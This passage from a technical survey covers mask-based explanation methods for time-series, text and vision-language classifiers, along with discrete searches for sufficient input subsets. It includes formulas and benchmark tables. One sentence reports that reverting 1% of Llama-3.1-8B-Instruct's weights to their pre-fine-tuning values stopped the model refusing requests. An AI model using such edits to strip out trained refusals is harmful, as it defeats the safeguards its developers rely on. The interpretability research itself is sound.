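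To demonstrate the bias, they ranked cells by integrated gradients in two ways and removed the top 10% from the MIMIC-III series. When they ignored the sign of the attribution, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 85.5% when they kept the sign, so that the removed cells all pushed the prediction in the same direction. The signed ranking changed more predictions than Extrmask (93.0% stayed the same) and ContraLSP (98.1%), without any mask search.

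Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the cells one at a time and adds up every movement of the output:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\lVert f(x_k)-f(x_{k+1})\bigr\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked cells, and the double bars add up the absolute changes in all class probabilities. In the example, each removal shifts both the probability of death and the probability of survival by 0.2, so the total is 0.8 instead of 0. A companion metric, for which a smaller total is better, removes the lowest-ranked cells first.

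They also propose TIMING, a version of integrated gradients that keeps random stretches of the series at their real values along the path. The table gives their MIMIC-III results when removed cells are replaced with zeros. The two middle columns give results for removing 20% of the cells at once, and CPD is computed by removing the top 50 cells one at a time.

| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | Average fall in class probability (higher is better) | CPD (higher is better) |
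|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.001 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.004 | 0.366 |

ContraLSP is the best method in the first column and the worst in the last. Jang and colleagues conclude that mask methods tend to give no importance to cells that oppose the prediction. A plausible reason is that dropping the lactate and the blood pressure together leaves the output unchanged and reduces the mask's area, so the mask objective favors leaving out both.

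CPD has its own bias, though, against masks that are nearly on-or-off, because it tests a ranking of cells, while a mask is meant to identify a set of cells that matter jointly. If a mask gives the value 1 to 300 cells, their order is arbitrary, and so is the choice of the first 50. ContraLSP cuts its gates off at exactly 1, which may explain part of its very low score. This is also consistent with ContraLSP doing worse than integrated gradients when 10% of the cells were removed and much better at 20%.

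CPD adds up changes in the prediction without letting them cancel, so it also counts any erratic reaction to an unfamiliar input as importance. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method could inflate its score by alternating between cells that support the prediction and cells that oppose it. Their method's lead over integrated gradients is about the size of the standard error on MIMIC-III, but it is much larger on Boiler, another of their datasets, where their method scores 1.578 against 0.752.

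The disagreement is partly about what the user wants to know. A doctor who asks which readings together led to a forecast of death needs a test that removes supporting evidence as a group, while a doctor who asks which readings affected the network's output at all needs something like CPD.

The replacement value can distort either kind of test. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) points out that a classifier may associate a value such as zero with one class. This could happen with MIMIC-III. Most intensive-care patients survive, so filling cells with dataset averages probably makes the network more likely to predict survival. A prediction of survival would then hardly ever change, even if a method had found the evidence for it, which would help explain why so many predictions stay the same.

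*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares two other metrics that differ in the same respects. One ignores cells with negative attributions and fills the gaps with random draws from a chosen distribution. The other ranks cells by the absolute value of their attributions and fills the gaps with readings from a series of the opposite class.

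### Benchmarks and methods in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one metric since. *TimeSliver* (2026) tests supporting and opposing time points separately. For supporting points, it sets everything except the highest-ranked points to zero in both the training and test data, then retrains four architectures. The retrained models have learned from masked inputs, but the score measures these new models instead of the original. When the relevant points are unknown, *CoLaX* (2026), which still includes Dynamask among its competitors, measures how well the original classifier performs after occlusion.

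In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), integrated gradients did better than Dynamask on data with known relevant points. Integrated gradients had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.752 on FreqShapes, 0.576 on SeqComb-UV and 0.418 on electrocardiograms, compared with 0.220, 0.442 and 0.328 for Dynamask. On SeqComb-UV, Dynamask had higher precision (0.878 against 0.816) but a recall of only 0.103, so the cells it scored highly were mostly relevant, but it gave low scores to most of the relevant cells. These results reverse the ranking that Crabbé and van der Schaar reported on State in 2021.

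Inconsistent test data may explain some of these reversals. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, notes that each study builds its own synthetic data from scratch, and offers a shared software package. The package adds a distinctive pattern to a background signal within a known window and records that window as the correct answer. This standardizes the data and the scoring, though a trained network may still rely on something outside the window.

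Newer methods also change what the mask covers. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) masks a representation of the series by both time and frequency, since a cell-by-cell mask is a clumsy way to show that a network responds to a repeating pattern. The paper describes masking methods as the dominant approach to explaining time-series models.

Clinical records cause a further difficulty because staff take measurements at irregular times. The MIMIC-III experiments use an hourly grid and fill each gap with the last available value. If lactate is tested at hour 3 and again at hour 15, the cells between them hold copies of the first result, and a mask may give importance to a measurement nobody took. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) instead adapts Dynamask to a model that reads a list of recorded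 events, and reports importance only for cells with a real measurement. The mask multiplies each event's vector, which combines the reading, the variable name and the time. Lowering a mask value therefore weakens all three together, and the model receives a kind of event that no patient record contains.

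## Masks over words: explaining text models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. A mask over text usually has one value per token, and the search mixes each token's embedding with a replacement embedding $b$, as it mixes pixels with replacement content.

The mixture causes more trouble in text than in images. A colour halfway between a pixel's colour and grey also occurs in real photographs, but the point halfway between the embedding of "good" and $b$ corresponds to no word, so the model never received it in training. Gradient descent passes through such points and can settle on one, even if neither keeping nor removing the word would have the same effect.

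When a mask removes whole words, the model's score may change because the text lost evidence, gained new evidence or became ungrammatical. For example, deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "film was" leaves the ungrammatical "the not good".

### What stands in for a missing word

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove a token:

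- cut it out and close the gap;
- set its embedding to zeros;
- put in the mask token, a placeholder that models like BERT learn to fill in during their first round of training;
- let a language model fill the gap, and average the predictions over its suggestions;
- leave it in place but block attention to it, so that no other token can draw information from it.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and the similar RoBERTa on two tasks, then removed the same randomly chosen tokens in each of the five ways. Blocking attention and using the mask token preserved accuracy best. Using zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than using the mask token, and deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging over a language model's suggestions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

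The last result is surprising, because filled-in sentences should look the most natural. But a language model may replace a reviewer's "dull" with "wonderful", and a changed prediction would then be correct. Accuracy is a fairer measure of how unfamiliar the altered sentences are for the four methods that add no new words.

Hase and colleagues also give an unusual reason for avoiding off-manifold inputs, which is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. They argue that, for a single trained model, the edit is clearly what lowered the score. But suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and explains its predictions by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Random initialization and training settings largely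 determine that output.

Their remedy is to train the model on each text together with a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of its tokens, under the same label. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement then hardly mattered. As with the networks that Jain and colleagues retrained, the resulting explanations describe the retrained model, but the loss of accuracy is small enough that a developer could deploy that model instead of the original.

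### Learned noise on words and hidden states

Noise offers another way to avoid choosing a replacement word. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, add Gaussian noise to each word's embedding and learn how much each word tolerates. If $\sigma_i$ is the noise level of word $i$, $s$ is a hidden state computed from the original text and $\Phi(\tilde{x})$ is the same state computed from the noisy text, they minimize

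$$L(\sigma) = -\sum_i \ln \sigma_i + \frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \Phi(\tilde{x}) - s\rVert^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right]$$

where $K$ is the length of an embedding, $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the hidden state and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The first term rewards noise and the second penalizes any change in the hidden state. In "It is very funny!", the noise on "it" can grow large, while the noise on "funny" has to stay small.

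A linear example shows that the noise levels measure sensitivity. If each word is a single number and the hidden state is a weighted sum of them, the best noise level for a word is inversely proportional to the size of its weight. A word with weight 3 tolerates a third as much noise as a word with weight 1, whatever the values of the two words. Plain gradients in a linear model don't depend on the input values either, a property Fong and Vedaldi criticized. Sensitivity is a reasonable measure of how much information about a word a layer retains, which is what Guan and colleagues ask, but it is a weaker guide to which words caused a prediction.

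Guan and colleagues used the method to compare models. In a small transformer trained with a strong penalty on its weights, the last layer retained only the word "rare" from a positive film review. When the penalty was halved, the layer also retained "charm", but not "memorable". They concluded that the penalty was too strong, which may explain the model's lower accuracy. Most of this evidence is heat maps of single sentences, which they compared by eye.

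Jiang and colleagues put the noise inside BERT instead, using the information bottleneck and the same upper bound on information as for images. They removed the 11% of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell. They ran this test on BERT without the bottleneck, so the noise could not lower that probability.

| Dataset | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | Bottleneck |
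|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| RTE (the same question, smaller dataset) | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

The bottleneck found the most influential words in film reviews and sentence pairs but not in news articles, where no method had much effect. The topic of an article probably shows in many words, so removing a few changes little.

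The bottleneck was placed after the ninth of BERT's 12 layers. By that layer the tokens have exchanged information, so the maps have the same location problem as those for vision transformers. Jiang and colleagues got their best maps with the bottleneck after layer 1, 8 or 9. They compared layers on IMDB, so the IMDB result may be inflated.

### Hindsight bias

Guan's noise and Jiang's bottleneck are both fitted to one text at a time. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) argue in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that a mask fitted this way can misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

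Their example is a small network that reads up to ten digits and decides, with more than 99% accuracy, whether one given digit occurs more often than another. Suppose the question is whether there are more 8s than 1s, and the sequence is 8, 8, 8, 1, 3. The smallest set of digits that preserves the answer is a single 8, since one 8 is more than no 1s. But a network that looked at only one 8 could not be right so often, so this one must count both digits.

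De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. A search that already has the answer can discard digits the network had to read to find it. The 1 can never appear in the smallest sufficient set, because it counts against the answer.

Their method, DiffMask, trains small classifiers to predict the mask from the model's own hidden states:

1. Run the model on a text and record the hidden states of every layer.
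2. Let one classifier per layer vote, for each token, on whether to keep it.
3. Keep a token only if every classifier up to a chosen layer votes for it.
4. Replace the other tokens with a learned vector $b$, which is the same for all texts, and run the model again.
5. Adjust the classifiers and $b$ to drop as many tokens as possible while the output stays close to the original.

The classifiers have to work for the whole dataset and can use only what the model has computed up to that layer. They can therefore drop a token only if the hidden states already indicate that it is not needed. Once the classifiers are trained, explaining a new text requires no search.

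DiffMask minimizes the expected number of kept tokens, subject to a limit on how much the output may change. Training raises the penalty weight on the output change whenever the change exceeds the limit, so the user sets the limit instead of the weight. For sentiment classification, the limit was a divergence of 0.5 nats. At that limit, the probability of a class the model was originally certain of can fall to about 0.61.

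Counting kept tokens gives no gradient, because a token is either in or out. DiffMask solves this with random gates that are often exactly zero. For each token, a classifier outputs a number $\gamma$, and the gate is

$$z = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\, 1.2\,s - 0.2)\bigr), \qquad s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \gamma}{0.2}\right)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. (The printed formula runs in the opposite direction, which does not fit the description.) Any $s$ below one sixth closes the gate completely. The probability that the gate is open works out to $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\gamma + 0.32)$, which is 0.58 at $\gamma = 0$ and 0.16 at $\gamma = -2$. This probability changes smoothly, so gradient descent can lower the expected number of open gates. It also serves as the token's importance in the finished map, because even a slightly open gate lets information through.

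### A task with a known answer

The correct explanation for the digit task is known in advance. De Cao and colleagues designed the network so that its first layer could not count. When they plotted that layer's states, the digits in the question separated cleanly from the rest, so the first layer filters and the next one counts. A correct map of these hidden states gives equal weight to every 8 and every 1, and none to other digits.

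They measured the distance between each method's map and this answer on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. DiffMask scored 0.00, Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck 0.18, and Guan and colleagues' noise 0.24. Integrated gradients and an exact search for the smallest set both scored 0.27.

The task suits DiffMask because its classifiers can easily extract the information they need from the hidden states. But this does not explain why the exact search failed, since the search found the true minimum for each sequence and that minimum still described the computation poorly.

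The same thing happened with a BERT-based question-answering model that was asked where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl. The passage gave the practice sites and hotels of both teams. The exact search kept little more than the answer and dropped the question. DiffMask kept the question, both mentions of practising and the names that could have been answers. It dropped the name of the Broncos' hotel only at layers 13 to 16 of 24.

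Training DiffMask on many texts protects it from hindsight bias. When De Cao and colleagues fitted it to one sentence at a time, it removed every hidden state in every layer, because it had learned a replacement vector that suited that sentence. Extrmask's learned replacement for time series can leak evidence in a similar way. Schulz and colleagues recommend fitting a mask to each image separately rather than using their trained alternative. De Cao and colleagues reply that the trained alternative is also open to hindsight bias, because it reads later layers.

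DiffMask's classifier may detect from the hidden state that a token is unnecessary, but that does not prove that the model uses this information. The map shows what information is available at each layer, but not how the model computes its answer.

### Fitting each text with a stricter objective

One can also keep fitting each text and make the objective stricter. Brinner and Zarrieß's *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, first published in 2023, does this with a method called MaRC. It aims at three properties: sufficiency (the kept words alone give the prediction), comprehensiveness (the remaining words do not) and compactness (the kept words form a few longer passages). The loss is

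$$L = -\log P_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m)\bigr) + \log P_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(1-m)\bigr) + \alpha_1\,\bar{m}^2 - \frac{\alpha_2}{n}\sum_i \ln \sigma_i$$

The first term rewards sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. The third is an area penalty on the average mask value $\bar{m}$.

The last term encourages compactness by letting words influence their neighbours. Each word has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the mask value of word $j$ is

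$$m_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Bigr)$$

In "not good", suppose "good" has a weight of 4 and a width of 2, while "not" has a weight of −1 and a negligible width. On its own, "not" would have a mask value of 0.27. The neighbouring "good" raises that value to 0.81, so the explanation includes the word that reverses the meaning. The loss rewards larger widths but doesn't require them, so a mask can still have a sharp edge where the other loss terms favour one.

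Comprehensiveness reduces hindsight bias without removing it. It requires that the words left out no longer give the same answer, which for the sequence 8, 8, 8, 1, 3 is "more 8s". Selecting one 8 fails because it leaves out two 8s and a 1, which still give that answer. The smallest valid selection is therefore two 8s, which is closer to the evidence the network counted but still omits the 1. Such a mask can correctly describe how the output responds to edits while omitting digits that the network read.

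Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified the rating. The first two columns show agreement with those markings, for single words and for whole passages. The last two show the average drop in the probability of the correct class when only the top-ranked words are kept and when they are removed.

| Method | Words | Passages | Only top words kept (lower is better) | Top words removed (higher is better) |
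|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| MaRC without comprehensiveness | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| MaRC without compactness | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |

MaRC's explanations match human ones best, but they are not the most faithful to the model. Shapley value sampling adds words in random order and credits each with the change in score, which is close to what the last two columns measure. Removing the comprehensiveness term worsens every result. Removing the compactness term lowers agreement on passages by almost half but slightly improves the last column, so this term mainly makes the explanation more like a human one. MaRC takes two to three minutes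 per text with BERT.

### Gradient masks against random guesses

Since a text often has few tokens, gradient descent may not be needed to find a good mask. Hase and colleagues compared several methods using the same compute budget, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. Their gradient search follows Fong and Vedaldi but samples on-or-off masks at each step, which avoids blended embeddings. Random search tries random subsets of tokens and keeps the best. Parallel local search starts from ten random subsets and makes small changes to each, keeping only changes that improve the result.

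The table shows how many percentage points the probability falls in ordinary BERT models when only a few tokens remain and when a few are removed. The MaRC test used the same measures.

| Dataset | Kept (lower is better): gradient | Kept: random | Kept: local | Removed (higher is better): gradient | Removed: random | Removed: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 53.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
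| BoolQ | 5.1 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 30.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −10.6 | −17.1 | −20.8 | 31.7 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| FEVER | 0.7 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 19.3 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | −0.1 | −7.4 | −10.2 | 20.2 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

Random search beat the gradient mask in every row, and also on the models retrained with missing tokens. Part of the reason is that random search selects the mask that scores best on the evaluation measure, while the gradient search minimizes a related loss and returns its last mask, not its best. Short texts also favour random search, because a 20-token sentence has only 190 subsets of two tokens and 1,000 tries cover nearly all of them. A photograph masked on a 28 by 28 grid has far too many subsets for that, so the result does not carry over to images.

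De Cao and colleagues found a similar gap using an exact search on sentences of up to 25 words. Their gates, fitted to each sentence separately, found an optimal solution only 33% of the time.

The scores also depended on how familiar the models were with edited texts. On BoolQ, the random search's score for removing tokens fell from 55.8 points on the ordinary models to 31.6 on the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a subset of tokens that pushes the probability to 0 or 1 when the model has never seen edited texts.

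### Large language and vision-language models

Prompts can run to thousands of tokens, and testing each mask requires a pass through a large model. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) identifies the number of possible subsets and the computation each query requires as the two main obstacles. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids repeated deletions by learning to predict their effect from the model's attention weights.

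Most large language models also lack a mask token, because they learn to predict the next token, not to fill gaps. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), these models never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces all the prompt tokens under study at once with the end-of-sequence token, then divides the resulting change in the response's score among the replaced tokens. The end-of-sequence token normally marks the end of a text, so a row of them in the middle of a prompt is unusual too.

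Unlike these two methods, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) optimizes a mask, but over a model's internal components and weights instead of its input. Like extremal perturbations, it has no sparsity penalty, and it selects a set number of components with a differentiable top-$k$ operation. On a benchmark for locating the parts of a model that cause its behaviour, it scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best method. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, returning 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model refusing requests while preserving its capabilities.

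Mask search over inputs has gone further with models that answer questions about pictures. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted iGOS++ to them. The answer is a sentence, so the search first needs a single score. When the model LLaVA-1.5 names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture, many of the tokens follow from grammar or from the start of his name, and their probabilities hardly change if the picture is blurred. Xing and colleagues therefore compute, for each token $a_t$ of the answer,

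$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{image}) - \log P(a_t \mid \text{blurred image})$$

given the question and the earlier tokens. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.03 gets 3.4, and one that falls from 0.99 to 0.98 gets 0.01. The score $f$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens above a threshold, leaving out the first token of the answer.

The search then minimizes

$$L(m) = f\bigl(\tilde{x}(m)\bigr) - f\bigl(\tilde{x}(1-m)\bigr) + \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t}\lVert 1-m\rVert_2 + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{BTV}(m)$$

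This hybrid objective selects the region where $m$ is low. BTV is a smoothness penalty. The $\lambda_2$ term makes the problem easier at the start, which reduces the risk of a poor local optimum, and fades as the step number $t$ grows. Xing and colleagues replace the two masks of iGOS++ with a single mask, which is easier to optimize.

They tested three models on four sets of questions. Their masks had better deletion and insertion scores than every competing method in all 24 comparisons, although the search that produces the masks optimizes nearly the same quantities. For LLaVA-OneVision on CV-Bench, a set of questions that require looking closely at the image, the deletion score was 0.295 and the insertion score was 0.924, compared with 0.443 and 0.630 for the best competing method on each score.

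The models relied on the image to different degrees. On MMVP, another set of visual questions, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% for a quarter of the questions. For Cambrian, which combines several image encoders, the drop was that small for only 3.3% of the questions. When blurring the whole image has so little effect, a mask explains little because the answer barely depends on any region.

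Xing and colleagues also found correct answers based on irrelevant regions and wrong answers based on relevant ones, for example when LLaVA-1.5 counted objects. Using a larger language model did not significantly change which regions mattered, but changing the image encoder did. Models that processed the image at several resolutions relied on finer details, and models with several encoders relied on broader areas. The search scores each token of the original answer as if the model had already written the ones before it, so the mask does not show what the model would have written after the edit.

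Gradient-based masks for models of this size also need a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs stored intermediate results from the whole network. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) reports using substantially less memory with a greedy search over image regions, which needs only the model's outputs.

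## Discrete search for minimal sufficient inputs

Hase and colleagues' random search, which beat gradient masks on short texts, tried only on-or-off masks and scored each one directly. Other discrete searches do this more systematically. In these searches, each input element, such as a word or a pixel, is either present or replaced, so the search never depends on a half-faded pixel or a point between two word embeddings.

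Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset (SIS) as a minimal set of elements that keeps the score at or above a threshold $\tau$ when all the other elements are replaced. An input can contain several such sets, so they look for a collection of subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that share no elements and meet three conditions:

1. Each subset is sufficient on its own, so $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$.
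2. No smaller part of any subset is sufficient.
3. The elements outside the collection, taken together, are not sufficient.

Here $x_S$ is the input with the elements in $S$ unchanged and every other element set to its average value in the dataset.

### Removing elements one at a time

Checking every subset is impossible for all but tiny inputs, so Carter and colleagues use a method called backward selection:

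1. Try removing each remaining element in turn, and permanently remove the one whose loss leaves the score highest.
2. Repeat until no elements are left, and record the order of removal.
3. Restore the elements in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored elements are the first subset.
4. Remove that subset from the original input and return to step 1 with what remains.
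5. Stop when the remaining elements score below $\tau$.

Suppose the photograph of two Pomeranians has four patches: the left dog's face, the left dog's body, the right dog and some snow. The score starts at 0.05. The left dog's face adds 0.6 and its body adds 0.3. The right dog adds 0.8, but only the larger of the two dogs' totals counts. The snow subtracts 0.05. With $\tau = 0.7$, the first round goes as follows.

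| Patches present | Score without left face | Without left body | Without right dog | Without snow | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Snow |
| Left face, left body, right dog | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 | | Right dog |
| Left face, left body | 0.35 | 0.65 | | | Left body |
| Left face | 0.05 | | | | Left face |

Restoring the left face gives a score of 0.65, which is too low. Adding the left body raises it to 0.95, so the first subset is the left dog. The right dog and the snow together still score 0.80, so the search runs a second round and selects the right dog alone, which scores 0.85. The snow alone scores 0, so the search stops with two subsets.

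Step 2 continues after the score falls below the threshold because the score can rise above it again. For one handwritten 9, the score dropped below 0.7 and then rose back above it as more pixels were removed. Stopping at the first drop would have returned a much larger subset than necessary.

### What the search guarantees

The search guarantees that dropping any single element from a subset it finds would bring the score below the threshold. Step 3 stops at the first set that reaches the threshold, so the previous set, with one element fewer, scored below it. Step 1 had removed that element because doing so left the highest score, so removing any other element would also leave a score below the threshold.

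This does not guarantee that the subset is the smallest possible. In the example, the search first returned two patches, although the right dog alone was enough. The search follows a single path of removals, and that path went through the dog with the higher score.

Dropping two elements at once can also keep the score above the threshold when dropping any one of them does not. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a film review contains the words "not", "bad" and "good", which together score 0.9 for a positive rating. "Not bad" scores 0.6, "bad good" 0.5 and "not good" 0.1, so no single word can be dropped. But "good" alone scores 0.9. The search removes "good" first, because "not bad" is the highest-scoring pair, and returns all three words.

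The third condition is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. De Cao and colleagues trained a network to compare counts of digits, and its output for the sequence 8, 8, 8, 1, 3 is "more 8s than 1s". The search returns one 8, then another, and stops because the remaining digits, 8, 1 and 3, contain as many 1s as 8s. The collection therefore omits the third 8, which is also sufficient on its own, and the 1, which the network had to read.

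For some simple models, the search finds the right answer. If the score depends only on a weighted sum of the elements, Carter and colleagues show that the first subset contains the elements with the largest contributions, and no other set of the same size scores higher. If any one of several separate patterns is enough for the network to accept the input, the search returns each pattern as its own subset. If all of the patterns are required, the search returns them together.

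### Cost and replacement values

The search tries every element in the first step and one fewer in each later step, so one pass over $p$ elements takes $p(p+1)/2$ evaluations of the network. A 28 by 28 handwritten digit or mask has 784 elements and needs 307,720 evaluations. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 elements and needs about 1.26 billion. Each further subset adds another pass over the remaining elements. Batching the trials within a step shortens the running time but does not reduce the total computation.

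The method needs no gradients, so it works with any model whose outputs the user can read. It needs a replacement value, and Carter and colleagues chose the average because it disturbed predictions least. In a network that rates beer reviews, replacing a random word with the average embedding produced rating changes with a standard deviation of 0.013, compared with 0.018 for a word drawn at random from the corpus. Zeros, a padding token and deleting the word all caused larger changes.

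If the average input scores above $\tau$, the search returns nothing. Carter and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the network would make the same decision by default for many inputs. For a model that usually predicts survival, for example, the method would often give no explanation for that prediction.

### Beer reviews, DNA and handwritten digits

The beer-review network predicts a reviewer's rating of aroma, appearance or taste and feel, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of the review. For strong predictions about aroma, the typical SIS contained 3.9% of the words. Carter and colleagues also built sufficient sets by adding words in the order given by other methods until the score reached the threshold. These sets typically contained 7.7% of the words for integrated gradients, 7.2% for LIME, and 5.1% for a ranking by the effect of masking each word separately. The SIS result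 is partly expected to be smaller, because only the SIS search is designed to find small sufficient sets.

People had marked the sentences about each aspect in 994 reviews, but the network often made a different prediction from those sentences alone than from the full review. In one review, it predicted 0.928 from the full text and about 0.30 less from the marked sentences. The sufficient subset for this review included words outside the marked sentences. Carter and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted in this case. Judging a map by its agreement with the marked sentences would have penalized it for describing the network correctly.

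The DNA experiment comes closer to having a known answer. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at short characteristic patterns called motifs. Carter and colleagues trained 422 networks on 422 datasets, each to predict whether one factor binds to a sequence of 101 bases. The subsets were significantly closer to the known motifs in the JASPAR database than the sets from every other method they tried. Most subsets formed short, recognizable patterns, although the search was not designed to favour neighbouring bases. This supports both the method and the networks, since a network that had learned something other than the motif would have produced a mismatch even with a perfect explanation.

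Carter and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a simpler fully connected one on handwritten digits. The two had similar accuracy (99.1% and 98.3%), but their sufficient subsets differed, and a subset from one network was usually not enough for the other. For the digit 4, the convolutional network needed only a few connected strokes in one part of the image, while the other network needed pixels spread over the whole digit. Carter and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is more likely to mistake other marks containing those strokes for a 4, although they did not test it on such marks.

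### Overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues looked for sufficient subsets partly because searching for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction can produce adversarial artifacts. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) later showed in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that sufficient subsets can look just as strange. They say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to people.

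On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 32 by 32 pixels, the original search looked for subsets that made a network at least 99% confident in the right class from these pixels alone. For three convolutional networks, the average subset contained between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 25 scattered pixels. The examples look like coloured specks on a flat background.

The original search would need about 4 billion evaluations to find a single subset of a 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet photograph, so the group developed Batched Gradient SIS. This method computes the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, drops the 100 pixels whose removal should leave the score highest, and repeats the process on the remaining pixels. It takes about 900 gradient evaluations per image. With ten graphics processors, the group processed 32 images in one to two minutes. The resulting subset always reaches the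 threshold, but it may contain pixels that aren't needed to reach it.

With this method, the network Inception-v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to be at least 90% confident. For a photograph of a pizza, these pixels covered the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky.

To test whether people could recognize images from the pixels the networks used, the group asked four participants to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images with only some of the pixels left. Participants were right 19.2% of the time with the best 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people reach roughly 94% on complete images.

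### Do the pixels carry real evidence?

The group argues that the pixels are genuine statistical evidence, because they come unaltered from the photographs and new networks can learn from them. They trained new networks on images that kept only the top 5% of pixels for CIFAR-10 and the top 10% for ImageNet, with the rest set to zero. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

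| Training images | Test images | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| Complete | Selected pixels | 94.8 | 73.9 | 45.1 |
| Complete | Random pixels | 10.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3 | 64.5 | 55.7 |

Ordinary networks performed at about chance on random pixels (third row), so they do not respond confidently and correctly to just any sparse picture. Their response depends on which pixels are selected.

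The fourth row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the class. The search keeps the pixels that best support the class the first network predicted from the complete photograph, so a new network could learn to infer that prediction from which pixels remain. Using the predicted class instead of the true one was meant to avoid leaking the correct label, but predictions that are right 95% of the time leak almost as much.

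The paper's own results suggest that the selection adds information. ResNet20, a smaller network, reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on complete images but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected, which should not happen if the selection only removed information. VGG16 also reached 94.9% on ResNet18's pixels, so both networks came close to ResNet18's own accuracy. When trained on ResNet20's pixels, the other two networks reached only about 92.5%, which was again the accuracy of the network that had selected the pixels.

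The control also did well on ImageNet. Inception-v3 reached 64.5% accuracy after training on a random 10% of pixels, only seven points below the result for selected pixels, and its top-five accuracy was slightly higher with random pixels (85.4% against 83.7%). A random tenth of a large photograph still shows its layout and colours, so learning from sparse pixels does not by itself mean that a dataset is defective.

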